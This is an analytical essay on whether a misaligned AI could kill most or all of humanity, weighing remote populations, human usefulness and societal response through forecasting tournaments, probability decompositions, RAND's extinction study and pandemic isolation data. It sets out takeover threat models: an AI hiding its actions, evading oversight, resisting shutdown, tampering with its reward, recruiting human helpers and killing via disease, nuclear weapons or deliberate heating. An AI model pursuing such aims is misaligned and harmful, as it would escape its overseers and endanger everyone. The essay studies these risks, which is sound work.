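# Remote populations, human usefulness and societal response as reasons to doubt AI-caused mass death

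## What do the three arguments claim?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence believe that advanced AI could kill most or all of humanity. They usually reason that developers will build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, that these systems will have goals nobody intended, and that people will lose the ability to correct or stop them. An AI would then kill people, either on purpose or by using the planet in a way that leaves no room for them. The claim reached a wide audience in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

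Many objections to the argument that AI could cause mass death concern its early steps, such as whether dangerous AI will ever exist. Three others assume it will and dispute how many people it would kill.

One argument is that people live all over the planet, including in places that an attack or a disease would reach last or not at all. Examples include the Sahara, where about two million people live, and the territories of tribes that avoid all contact with the outside world. These people pose no threat to an AI, so it would have little reason to make the great effort needed to find and kill them.

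Another argument is that people are useful for almost any goal an AI might have, because they work, build and repair things. On this view, an AI that took an interest in human affairs would be more likely to control people than destroy them, and would exterminate them only if it considered them a net harm.

The last argument, from societal response, is that people would go to great lengths to stay alive. An AI planning to do without them would first have to secure chip supplies, mines and robot factories. Meanwhile, the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India and other states could try to destroy it, perhaps with help from other AI systems that are nearly as capable.

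Forecasters made versions of all three arguments in a 2022 tournament and again in a smaller follow-up project in 2023. Rose Hadshar summarised the tournament's written rationales with the Forecasting Research Institute. The report on the 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, contains a similar list that is easy to misread. It gives three possible reasons why sceptical forecasters think AI is more likely to kill a great many people than to end humanity: remote populations, societal response, and the chance that "it is useful to some other goal". The "it" seems to mean the killing, so the point would be that an AI might gain something by killing billions but nothing by killing the rest. The argument from usefulness is different because it concerns the value of living people to an AI.

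### Takeover, mass death and extinction

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ryan Greenblatt uses a slightly stricter definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where the system must go egregiously against its developers' intentions without any other group of people controlling it. An AI that faithfully helps a terrorist is therefore dangerous but not misaligned in this sense.

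An AI takeover happens when misaligned systems gain effectively all power over the world. Greenblatt excludes power that the systems acquire by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the bargain. The definition does not require anyone to die. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe in itself, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguished loss of control from mass death in a statement quoted by Axios. He expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently if they build one without more robust alignment, but says only that most people could die if that happens.

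Deaths can also come without a takeover. Greenblatt notes that failed attempts at one might kill many people along the way.

Mass death means the death of a large share of humanity, but the threshold varies between sources. The 2022 tournament's threshold was more than 10% of people dying within five years, and the 2023 project's was more than 60%. The threshold that matters most below is half of humanity.

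The sources consider different outcomes, and the differences bear directly on the argument from remote places. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strict biological meaning of extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe that kills billions doesn't count if anyone survives. The tournament's extinction question also counted a fall in population below 5,000. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "existential catastrophe", which includes extinction but also a population that stays below one million for a million years, or a world economy that stays below $1 trillion a year for as long.

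If ten thousand people in isolated tribes outlived everyone else, this would be omnicide but not extinction, even on the tournament's definition of extinction. It would also be an existential catastrophe if the tribes' descendants never again numbered a million.

The three arguments concern AI systems more capable than today's, so the behaviour of current models does not settle any of them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That gap is not necessarily large, since the same article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

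### How the probabilities relate

Let D be the share of humanity that an AI catastrophe kills, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Extinction is the case D = 1. The partial outcome, in which more than half of humanity dies but some people survive, is the case where D lies between 0.5 and 1. These two cases cannot both happen, and together they cover every way in which most people die. So

P(D > 0.5) = P(extinction) + P(partial outcome).

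P(D > 0.5) can never be smaller than P(extinction), because extinction is one of the cases in which more than half of people die. A participant in the 2023 project made the same point about that project's thresholds, arguing that deaths above 60% must be at least as likely as deaths above 99.99%.

The partial outcome, in which most people die but some survive, can be less likely than extinction. Its probability is P(D > 0.5) minus P(extinction). Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a 12% chance and the partial outcome has a 3% chance, a quarter as much. The chance that most people die is the sum of the two, 15%, which is still higher than the chance that everyone dies.

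It follows that the partial outcome is less likely than extinction exactly when

P(extinction | D > 0.5) > 0.5,

that is, when a catastrophe that kills most people more often than not goes on to kill the rest. In the invented example this conditional probability is 12/15, or 80%. Somebody who thinks an AI catastrophe is very improbable can consistently hold this view, and so can somebody who thinks it nearly certain, because the claim is only about what happens to the survivors. John Clark Levin defends something close to it in a 2026 forum note, giving 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99% and 29% to extinction or a tiny captive remnant. (The match is not exact: a captive remnant is still a group of survivors, so under the definitions here it belongs to the partial outcome.)

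The inequality requires both probabilities to refer to the same kind of event over the same period, which is not always true of published questions. A catastrophe could cause extinction over several decades without 60% of humanity dying within any five-year period, so it could count towards one of the 2023 project's questions and not the other. Extinction through childlessness is another exception, since it need not involve killing anyone. Critch and Tsimerman explicitly exclude this possibility, as does the definition of D.

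### Where each argument applies

For a misaligned AI to cause extinction, several things have to happen:

1. The AI has a motive to kill people, or is indifferent to whether its actions kill them.
2. It has the means to kill most people.
3. Nobody mounts an effective response, and most people die.
4. The last survivors die too.

The indifference in step 1 matters because an AI could cause deaths without wanting anyone dead. Greenblatt describes three ways a takeover could lead to deaths. Killing large numbers of people may help an AI seize or keep power. An AI might also actively prefer to kill people, which he thinks unlikely. Or its industrial expansion, the rapid growth of factories, machines and power plants under its control, could make Earth uninhabitable as a by-product.

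The probability of extinction along this path is the product of the probabilities of its four steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The product of the first three is the probability that most people die. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that it then leads to a permanent existential outcome. They stress that this formula only organises the calculation, without estimating any probability, and that each step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI could wreck the world's institutions would not prove that it could kill the people in the last surviving village.

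The conditional form is important because the steps affect one another. One forecaster in the 2023 project, under the alias Kim, thought that the more powerful an AI is, the less it needs to exterminate anyone, and that the AIs that do need to are more likely to fail. If so, an AI will rarely have both the motive and the means for extermination. Another forecaster, Pascal, thought that an AI able to kill 60% of people would be clever enough to wait until it was certain of killing everyone. That would mean an AI that has reached step 3 will usually complete step 4 as well.

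In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robots take over nearly all work, and people lose their economic and then political influence. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them. Most of those who remain starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy. Nobody in the story intends to exterminate humanity. The argument from usefulness fails early in the story, when robots replace workers, and the argument from societal response fails when the protests fail. The story ends with most of the remaining people dead, and the argument from remote places is about what happens to the others.

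That argument applies to step 4. Two million people in the Sahara are about 0.025% of a world population of eight billion, so their survival makes almost no difference to whether most people die. Remoteness could prevent that only if about four billion people lived out of reach. The argument is a reason to move probability from extinction to the partial outcome. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a broader claim, that the logistics of killing even 10% of humanity would be formidable. That claim concerns step 2 and would need separate support, because the isolation of a few tribes is no evidence for it.

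Usefulness applies mainly at step 1, since an AI that needs people has a reason not to kill them. The strength of that reason depends on how many people it needs. An AI that relies on the ordinary world economy would have to keep billions alive, while one that needs a few thousand technicians could let everybody else die. In the second case, usefulness applies at step 4 and has the same effect as remoteness. Several forecasters clearly had small numbers in mind: one could imagine many ways in which an AI might prefer fewer humans to none. The need may also be temporary. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might avoid killing people in order to keep human allies "for some transitional period".

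People are useful in this sense if they help the AI achieve its other goals. An AI might also spare people because it cares about them slightly, but that is a separate argument with its own evidence.

Of the three arguments, societal response has the widest scope. It belongs at step 3, but governments and companies can also act earlier by preventing anyone from building an AI with the motive or the means. If they succeed early, there may be no deaths and no takeover. The other two arguments don't rule out a takeover, since people in remote places could survive under an AI that rules the planet, and useful people could live under one in large numbers with no say in their future.

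The invented numbers from above can show the difference. Each row below changes the starting point in one way only.

| Invented case | Extinction | Partial outcome | More than half die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Remote groups survive in two thirds of the extinction cases | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| The AI keeps a small workforce alive in a third of the extinction cases | 8% | 7% | 15% |
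| The AI needs, and spares, most people in a third of all cases | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| A response prevents half of all cases | 6% | 1.5% | 7.5% |

In the row for remote groups, the partial outcome becomes almost three times as likely as extinction. The argument from remote places is therefore in tension with the claim that the partial outcome is less likely than extinction. A person who holds that claim can accept that isolated groups would sometimes survive, but not that they usually would.

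The last row shows a response that works. A late response might save only a remnant, which would affect the figures in the same way as remoteness. A failed response could even make things worse. Levin expects that if an AI facing desperate human resistance was not defeated early, it would turn to extermination to remove the threat.

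## What did forecasters argue, and what probabilities did they give?

The forecasters who made these arguments in 2022 and 2023 also gave probabilities for mass death and extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The others were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and biology. (Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in her text but 88 superforecasters in her table, so she may have swapped the two figures.) About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the expert medians below cover only them.

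Scott Alexander reviewed the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He wrote that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, so that the two groups would converge on good predictions. Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts as they discussed them with a team. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments in either direction, and the organisers gave prizes for good rationales.

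Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning a higher score the closer those predictions were. This rewards people for understanding how others reason, which may go along with good judgement. But it can't detect a mistake that everybody shares, because participants score well by predicting that mistake.

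The table shows the median forecasts for AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years and for AI causing extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, more than 10% die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, more than 10% die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
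| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100 the experts' figure is almost six times the superforecasters' for mass death and about eight times for extinction.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even assuming AGI, then, the typical superforecaster gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving the century. Most of that confidence must come from believing that the AI won't want to kill people, that it won't be able to, or that somebody will stop it, rather than from doubting that powerful AI will arrive.

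### What the teams wrote

Team 339 called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction". The team thought that tracking everyone down would take so many resources that an AI would have to be "explicitly focused on causing human extinction" to attempt it. Team 337 pointed to how many people there are, how widely they are spread out, and their record of adapting to massive changes.

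Several teams cited remote peoples as a reason to doubt that AI would cause mass death. Team 344 put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand, twice the question's threshold, and added that these tribes need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Team 339 thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. Team 343 compared people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate.

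Team 342 went further and wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the most extreme biological weapon. That is right if extinction means nobody is left, but the tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. If all uncontacted people together number ten thousand, one tribe would probably fall below that threshold.

These passages mostly assume that an AI would have to go looking for people, but some of the rationales describe other ways people could die. Team 338 imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen content of the air to stop metal from corroding. Team 343 imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold (the team listed this as an argument for a lower forecast, apparently by mistake). Team 342 mentioned rival AIs that fight for control of the future and wipe out humanity as a by-product. In all of these scenarios,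 people on remote islands die of the same cause as everyone else, and the AI needs no reason to go there. Team 338 also answered the logistical argument by saying that AGI could develop "technologies not currently contemplated".

The teams also disagreed about human defence. Team 337 expected people to be "rather motivated to find ingenious ways to stay alive". Team 341 thought that states, protesters and criminals would attack AI systems, which have their own weaknesses, and that AGI systems might attack one another. Team 342 argued that AI could help defenders as well as attackers, though it conceded that vaccines and antidotes take time to produce at scale. Team 339 noted a general tendency to "under-forecast 'defense'" when there is no past record.

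However, forecasters on team 338 doubted that people could act quickly enough to rein in an AI that was suddenly out of control. Team 336 warned that there may not be many chances to get safety right. A member of team 337 suspected that people would discount the threat because it is so strange. Team 339 expected people to hand over important systems to AI for efficiency and convenience, so they might have to defend themselves with equipment that an AI already runs.

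The argument from usefulness gets much less space. It appears only in a passage from team 337, which wrote that "humans could be seen as a resource". The same passage says AIs might regard people as ants, a nuisance but easily dealt with. That comparison does little to support the argument, since people don't keep ants for their labour. None of the counter-arguments in Hadshar's summary addresses usefulness directly. The closest is team 341's point that people who noticed an AI tampering with its own reward would want to modify it or shut it down, which would give the AI a reason to see them as a danger even if they were useful workers.

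Nearly all the passages about remote peoples come from answers to the extinction question. Only team 341 made the broader claim about the logistics of killing even 10% of humanity, and it used almost the same sentence for both questions. The rationales record which arguments people made, but not how many people on a team accepted an argument or how much it changed anyone's forecast.

### Extinction as a share of catastrophe

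The forecasts give a rough idea of how much these arguments influenced participants. If participants had thought it nearly impossible to kill the last few thousand people, they should have given extinction a tiny probability compared with mass death. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, about 18% of their median for more than 10% of people dying (2.13%). The AI experts' median for extinction was 3%, or 25% of their median for more than 10% of people dying (12%).

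The same calculation gives much smaller shares for other dangers. The superforecasters put the chance that nuclear war kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, but the chance that it causes extinction at only 0.074%, a share of about 2%. For engineered pathogens, which participants forecast in the survey after the tournament, the share is just over 1%. Remote tribes are equally remote whatever the danger, so the superforecasters evidently thought that remoteness protects people much better from a nuclear war than from a hostile or indifferent AI, perhaps because an AI can keep going after a war would have ended.

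Their share for AI also rises with time, from 1% for 2030 to 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. This would make sense if they expected later systems to be more capable of killing everyone. However, the 2030 figures are so small that the ratio between them means little.

Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of mass death can misrepresent how likely the typical forecaster thinks extinction would be if mass death occurred. For example, three invented forecasters might give probabilities of 1%, 2% and 10% for mass death and, in the same order, 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.5% for extinction. The medians are 2% for mass death and 0.5% for extinction, so their ratio is 25%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 5% and 5%, so the typical forecaster in this group sees a 5% chance that mass death would include extinction, and none of the three has a ratio near 25%. Working out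 what the typical tournament participant thought would require the individual forecasts.

The tournament asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, but comparing extinction with the partial outcome requires a threshold of half. Every catastrophe that kills more than half of humanity also kills more than 10%, and extinction passes both thresholds, so a consistent forecaster must give extinction at least as large a share of the catastrophes above the higher one. The figures of 18% and 25% are therefore better read as minimums for this comparison, though the warning about medians still applies.

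### The 2023 collaboration

Neither group in the tournament persuaded the other. The Institute responded in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" participants whom the organisers expected to forecast more than 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organisers began their search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

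The participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

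The main question was about existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and a permanent collapse with some survivors. One group's median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the other's fell from 25% to 20%. A separate question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |
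| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 1% | 32% |

The sceptics thought mass death on this scale was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, which leaves plenty of room for outcomes where people survive and recover. The concerned group's figures were much closer together, with a median for existential catastrophe that was over 60% of its median for mass death. These are ratios of medians from groups of eleven, and an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. Still, the pattern suggests that the two groups disagreed about what would happen to survivors as well as about whether the catastrophe would happen.

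The two groups disagreed even more about the catastrophe itself, giving probabilities of 1% and 32% for the death of 60% of humanity. These figures would have been similar if the groups had differed only on whether a very small number of people would survive. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the disagreement was not only about that question.

In another survey, the organisers asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 from three separate causes. The concerned group's medians were 12% for AI causing it intentionally, 3% for AI causing it unintentionally and 0.5% for people misusing AI. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. The concerned group was therefore mostly worried about deliberate killing. An AI that intends to kill everyone has a reason to look for people in remote places, so distance protects them less from it than from an AI that only wants to remove its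 rivals.

Both sides agreed that killing everyone is hard. Gus, a sceptic (all names are aliases), listed this among his side's best arguments, and James, another sceptic, wrote that "extinction or near-extinction is really hard". When concerned participants had to summarise the sceptics' case, they made the same point. Zoe wrote that extinction "probably requires that the AI actively wants to kill everyone", and Pascal thought it extremely unlikely with current technology, at about 0.1%.

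Forecasters disagreed about whether killing everyone, including remote populations, would stay hard for a much more capable AI and whether such an AI would have a reason to do it. Blake, a sceptic, asked who would want to eradicate cockroaches from every inch of the Earth, since people kill the ones in their homes and leave the rest alone. Riley, on the concerned side, replied in effect that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of humanity probably wouldn't care about sparing the others. It would want their energy and materials, it might find their resistance a threat or a minor annoyance, and its building projects could kill them as a side effect. Xander added that an AI planning to expand into space would be shortest of resources at the start, while it still depended on Earth, so leaving people in control of the planet would set it back most then.

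Riley's argument is strongest where the survivors have something the AI wants. People in a remote desert hold few resources and offer no resistance, so for them the argument depends on the side effects of large-scale building. Blake's comparison also has a weakness, because humans have wiped out many species by taking over their land, without hunting down the last member.

On human usefulness, the sceptic Blake wrote that "one need not defeat humanity to use it". Another sceptic, Flint, wondered why people assume hostility when an AI might prefer subjugation or "uneven cooperation". Vincent, from the concerned group, could imagine an AI using people "for awhile", but expected it to discard them or stop providing for them once they became obsolete. On societal response, Stella, also from the concerned group, gave what she considered one of the sceptics' best arguments. She noted that most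 stories of extinction have one AI that is far smarter than every other agent. If progress is gradual, there will be many AI systems of nearly equal ability, and some may have an interest in stopping an attack or in upholding the existing social and economic order.

Events changed minds about societal response more than the debate did. The project ran just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when regulators and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts of existential catastrophe, and three of them gave the political and public response as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

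The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Over the next thousand years, they saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a steep fall in wellbeing, compared with 40% for the concerned group. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of the gap between the groups' forecasts for 2100 is therefore a disagreement about timing, and the three arguments have little to do with timing.

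### How reliable are these forecasts?

Some of the tournament's participants were unimpressed by it. In comments that readers reposted under Hadshar's summary, one person said the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster and that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion. He also said a teammate believed humans could not go extinct unless God decided on it. Another reported seeing forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third had a better experience and thought the best discussions came in the later stages. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, and that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype without looking at it closely.

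These are anecdotes, and the 2023 project partly addresses them. Its sceptics put in long hours and could explain the other side's arguments, but their median forecast barely moved. Lack of effort may have made the tournament's forecasts noisier, but it probably isn't why the superforecasters gave low probabilities.

Anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, is a more serious worry because the forecasts are guesses about something that has never happened. The organisers gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, and a commenter pointed out that four of the seven were exactly 5%. He also noted that the public's median estimate of extinction risk was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the Institute phrased the question. He suspected that the list had pulled the experts towards its figures. A participant whose own forecast was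 22% suspected instead that the list had held forecasts down, because people took its 10% figure as the most extreme respectable opinion and were reluctant to go above it. Both could be right about different people, so it is hard to know whether to correct the medians up or down.

The choice of experts may have raised their figures. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though the Institute says that its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. The organisers of the 2023 project picked people because they disagreed, so the medians of 1% and 32% describe two chosen groups and don't represent the opinion of experts or forecasters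 in general.

The tournament's scoring doesn't settle who is right either. The top fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring gave median probabilities of 1.82% for mass death by 2100 and 0.088% for extinction. The five AI experts in the top fifth of their group gave 3% and 0.24%, far below the other experts. These extinction probabilities are 5% to 8% of the mass death probabilities, compared with 18% to 25% for the full groups, which would support the argument that people in remote places would survive. But the superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small social group who had often discussed forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

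Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives some evidence of how their shorter-term forecasts turned out, based on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

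The rest of the check doesn't support the conclusion that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Across all the subjects, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Besides, forecasters who misjudge how fast AI improves are mostly wrong about when dangerous systems will arrive, which is little evidence about how many people would survive an attack by one.

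The 2023 project shows how unstable such judgements can be. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would revise their forecasts if AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, this scenario was among those that would alarm them most. When they spent about an hour on it, their median forecast of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 17%, lower than their initial forecast, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. A deadly incident would show that AI can kill, but it might also provoke a response that prevents something worse, so the answer depends on which effect a person thinks is stronger.

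People have explained the two sides' failure to persuade each other in different ways. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project suggested that the concerned side relied on theory because it was predicting a break with history, so the historical record was against it. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but that a long argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records counts heavily against the argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the stalemate in the tournament may have arisen because people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term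 but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried the others were.

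## Could an attack reach everyone?

Both sides in the 2023 project agreed that killing everyone would be hard, but they relied mostly on intuition. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to check that intuition in a study published in May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The study makes the most detailed case that people are too widely spread for an AI to kill them all, but it also describes a scenario in which being widely spread would not help.

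### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer and his colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Vermeer, who admits he began the work as a sceptic, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try. They didn't estimate a probability because they doubted that forecasts such as "0 to 10 percent by 2100" are much use to policymakers. They took three dangers that people often call existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and asked whether an AI could use any of them to kill everyone.

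They concluded that nuclear weapons could not kill everyone. Nine countries hold just over 12,000 warheads in total. If an AI somehow launched them all, the explosions, fallout and resulting cold would be cataclysmic, but some people would most likely survive. People are too numerous and too spread out to target directly, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team also calculated that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison alone is not very reassuring, because a much smaller meteor could still ruin most harvests.

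Vermeer's team was more worried about disease. They thought that a combination of diseases could probably reach a lethality of nearly 100% and spread around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening, since an AI would have to infect or kill them separately. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

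The team distinguished the warming that people are already causing from deliberate heating on a much larger scale. An AI that only sped up ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people would move to places that stayed habitable, if necessary to the poles. Deliberate heating could leave no such places. In the passages quoted in The Sociable, the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that AI's role in causing it is unclear.

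The heating scenario is a serious problem for the argument from remote places. Distance from other people helps against a disease, and usually against a bomb, but not against a planet too hot to live on. An AI that heated the planet would not need to know where anybody was, and the two million people in the Sahara would probably be among the first to die. So the study cannot support a general claim that humanity is too dispersed to kill. Its argument against this danger is that heating the planet that much would be very hard for an AI.

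Vermeer's team thought an AI would need to do four things to succeed in any of the three scenarios. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and conceal its actions for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers. The last is necessary because the infrastructure it depends on would otherwise fail as people died, while it still had survivors to deal with. Vermeer nevertheless wrote in Scientific American that somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, "perhaps even unintentionally".

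He also wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This seems reasonable for the three that his team examined, but they did not examine industrial expansion, which could make the planet uninhabitable without anyone intending it. According to the report, catastrophic heating must be deliberate because an AI would have to hide it from human observers, but an AI that had already taken over might not care whether they noticed.

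The RAND study is weak evidence against mass death. A nuclear war that falls "short of extinction" in RAND's sense could still kill most of humanity, and so could a disease that missed only a few isolated communities. If RAND is right about both threats, probability moves from extinction to the partial outcome, as in the remote groups row of the table of invented cases above.

### How many people would be left?

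The world has about 8.2 billion people, and very small percentages of that number are still large groups.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 820,000 survivors, 164 times the 2022 tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. To get below that threshold, it would have to kill all but about six people in every ten million. Scientific American gives the number of survivors at 99.99% as "more than 800,000", and Vermeer adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. However, they might not live long enough to do so.

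The percentages in the table are shares of all humanity. People usually describe a disease by its lethality, the share of infected people who die, and this can be very different. Let *a* be the share of humanity that a disease infects and *f* the share of infected people whom it kills. Then the share of humanity killed by the disease is

D = a × f.

Once a disease kills nearly everyone it infects, the number of survivors depends almost entirely on how many people it misses. If a disease killed 99.99% of the people it infected but infected only 90% of humanity, about 821 million people would survive. Of these, 820 million would never have caught it, and only about 740,000 would have recovered. Raising the lethality to 100% would kill only those 740,000 more. Even then, the disease would have to infect all but 5,000 people on Earth to meet the tournament's definition of extinction.

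Past pandemics have left many people uninfected. The 1918 influenza infected about a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, according to *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships*. If it had killed everyone it infected, two thirds of humanity would still have survived, and probably more, since people would have taken more care to avoid a disease that was always fatal. Even in a confined space, a virus may not infect everyone. COVID-19 broke out in 2020 on the *Greg Mortimer*, a cruise ship returning from the Antarctic with 217 people on board. *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* reports that 59% of them (about 128 people) tested positive and that one died.

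The formula leaves out deaths from causes other than the disease. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on how well different parts of the world could withstand a global catastrophe. They warn that a severe pandemic could bring down hospitals, supply chains and farming, and that this could kill far more people than the infection itself. People in a large city might escape the disease and then starve. This is a reason to expect D to be higher than *a* × *f*, but it applies least to small communities that grow or catch their own food.

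### How well has isolation worked?

The 1918 pandemic is the best test of whether isolation can keep people uninfected, because it spread almost everywhere but some places kept it out. The clearest comparison is between American Samoa and neighbouring Western Samoa, now the independent state of Samoa. American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships in November 1918. Influenza did not arrive there until 1920, and no deaths from it were recorded in a population of about 8,000. In Western Samoa, the pandemic killed between 19% and 22% of the population.

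*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compares 11 places in the region. Four of them (American Samoa, mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia) had a strict quarantine, which meant observing all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them ashore. In practice, officials held people for five or seven days. All four places delayed the arrival of influenza and had low death rates. Quarantine failed in Fiji and Tahiti, which released passengers who had no symptoms. Fiji lost about 5% of its people and Tahiti 19%. Other things mattered too, since New Zealand had no systematic border control and lost only 0.74%. McLeod and colleagues did not have the data to separate the effect of quarantine from those of poverty, crowding and earlier immunity.

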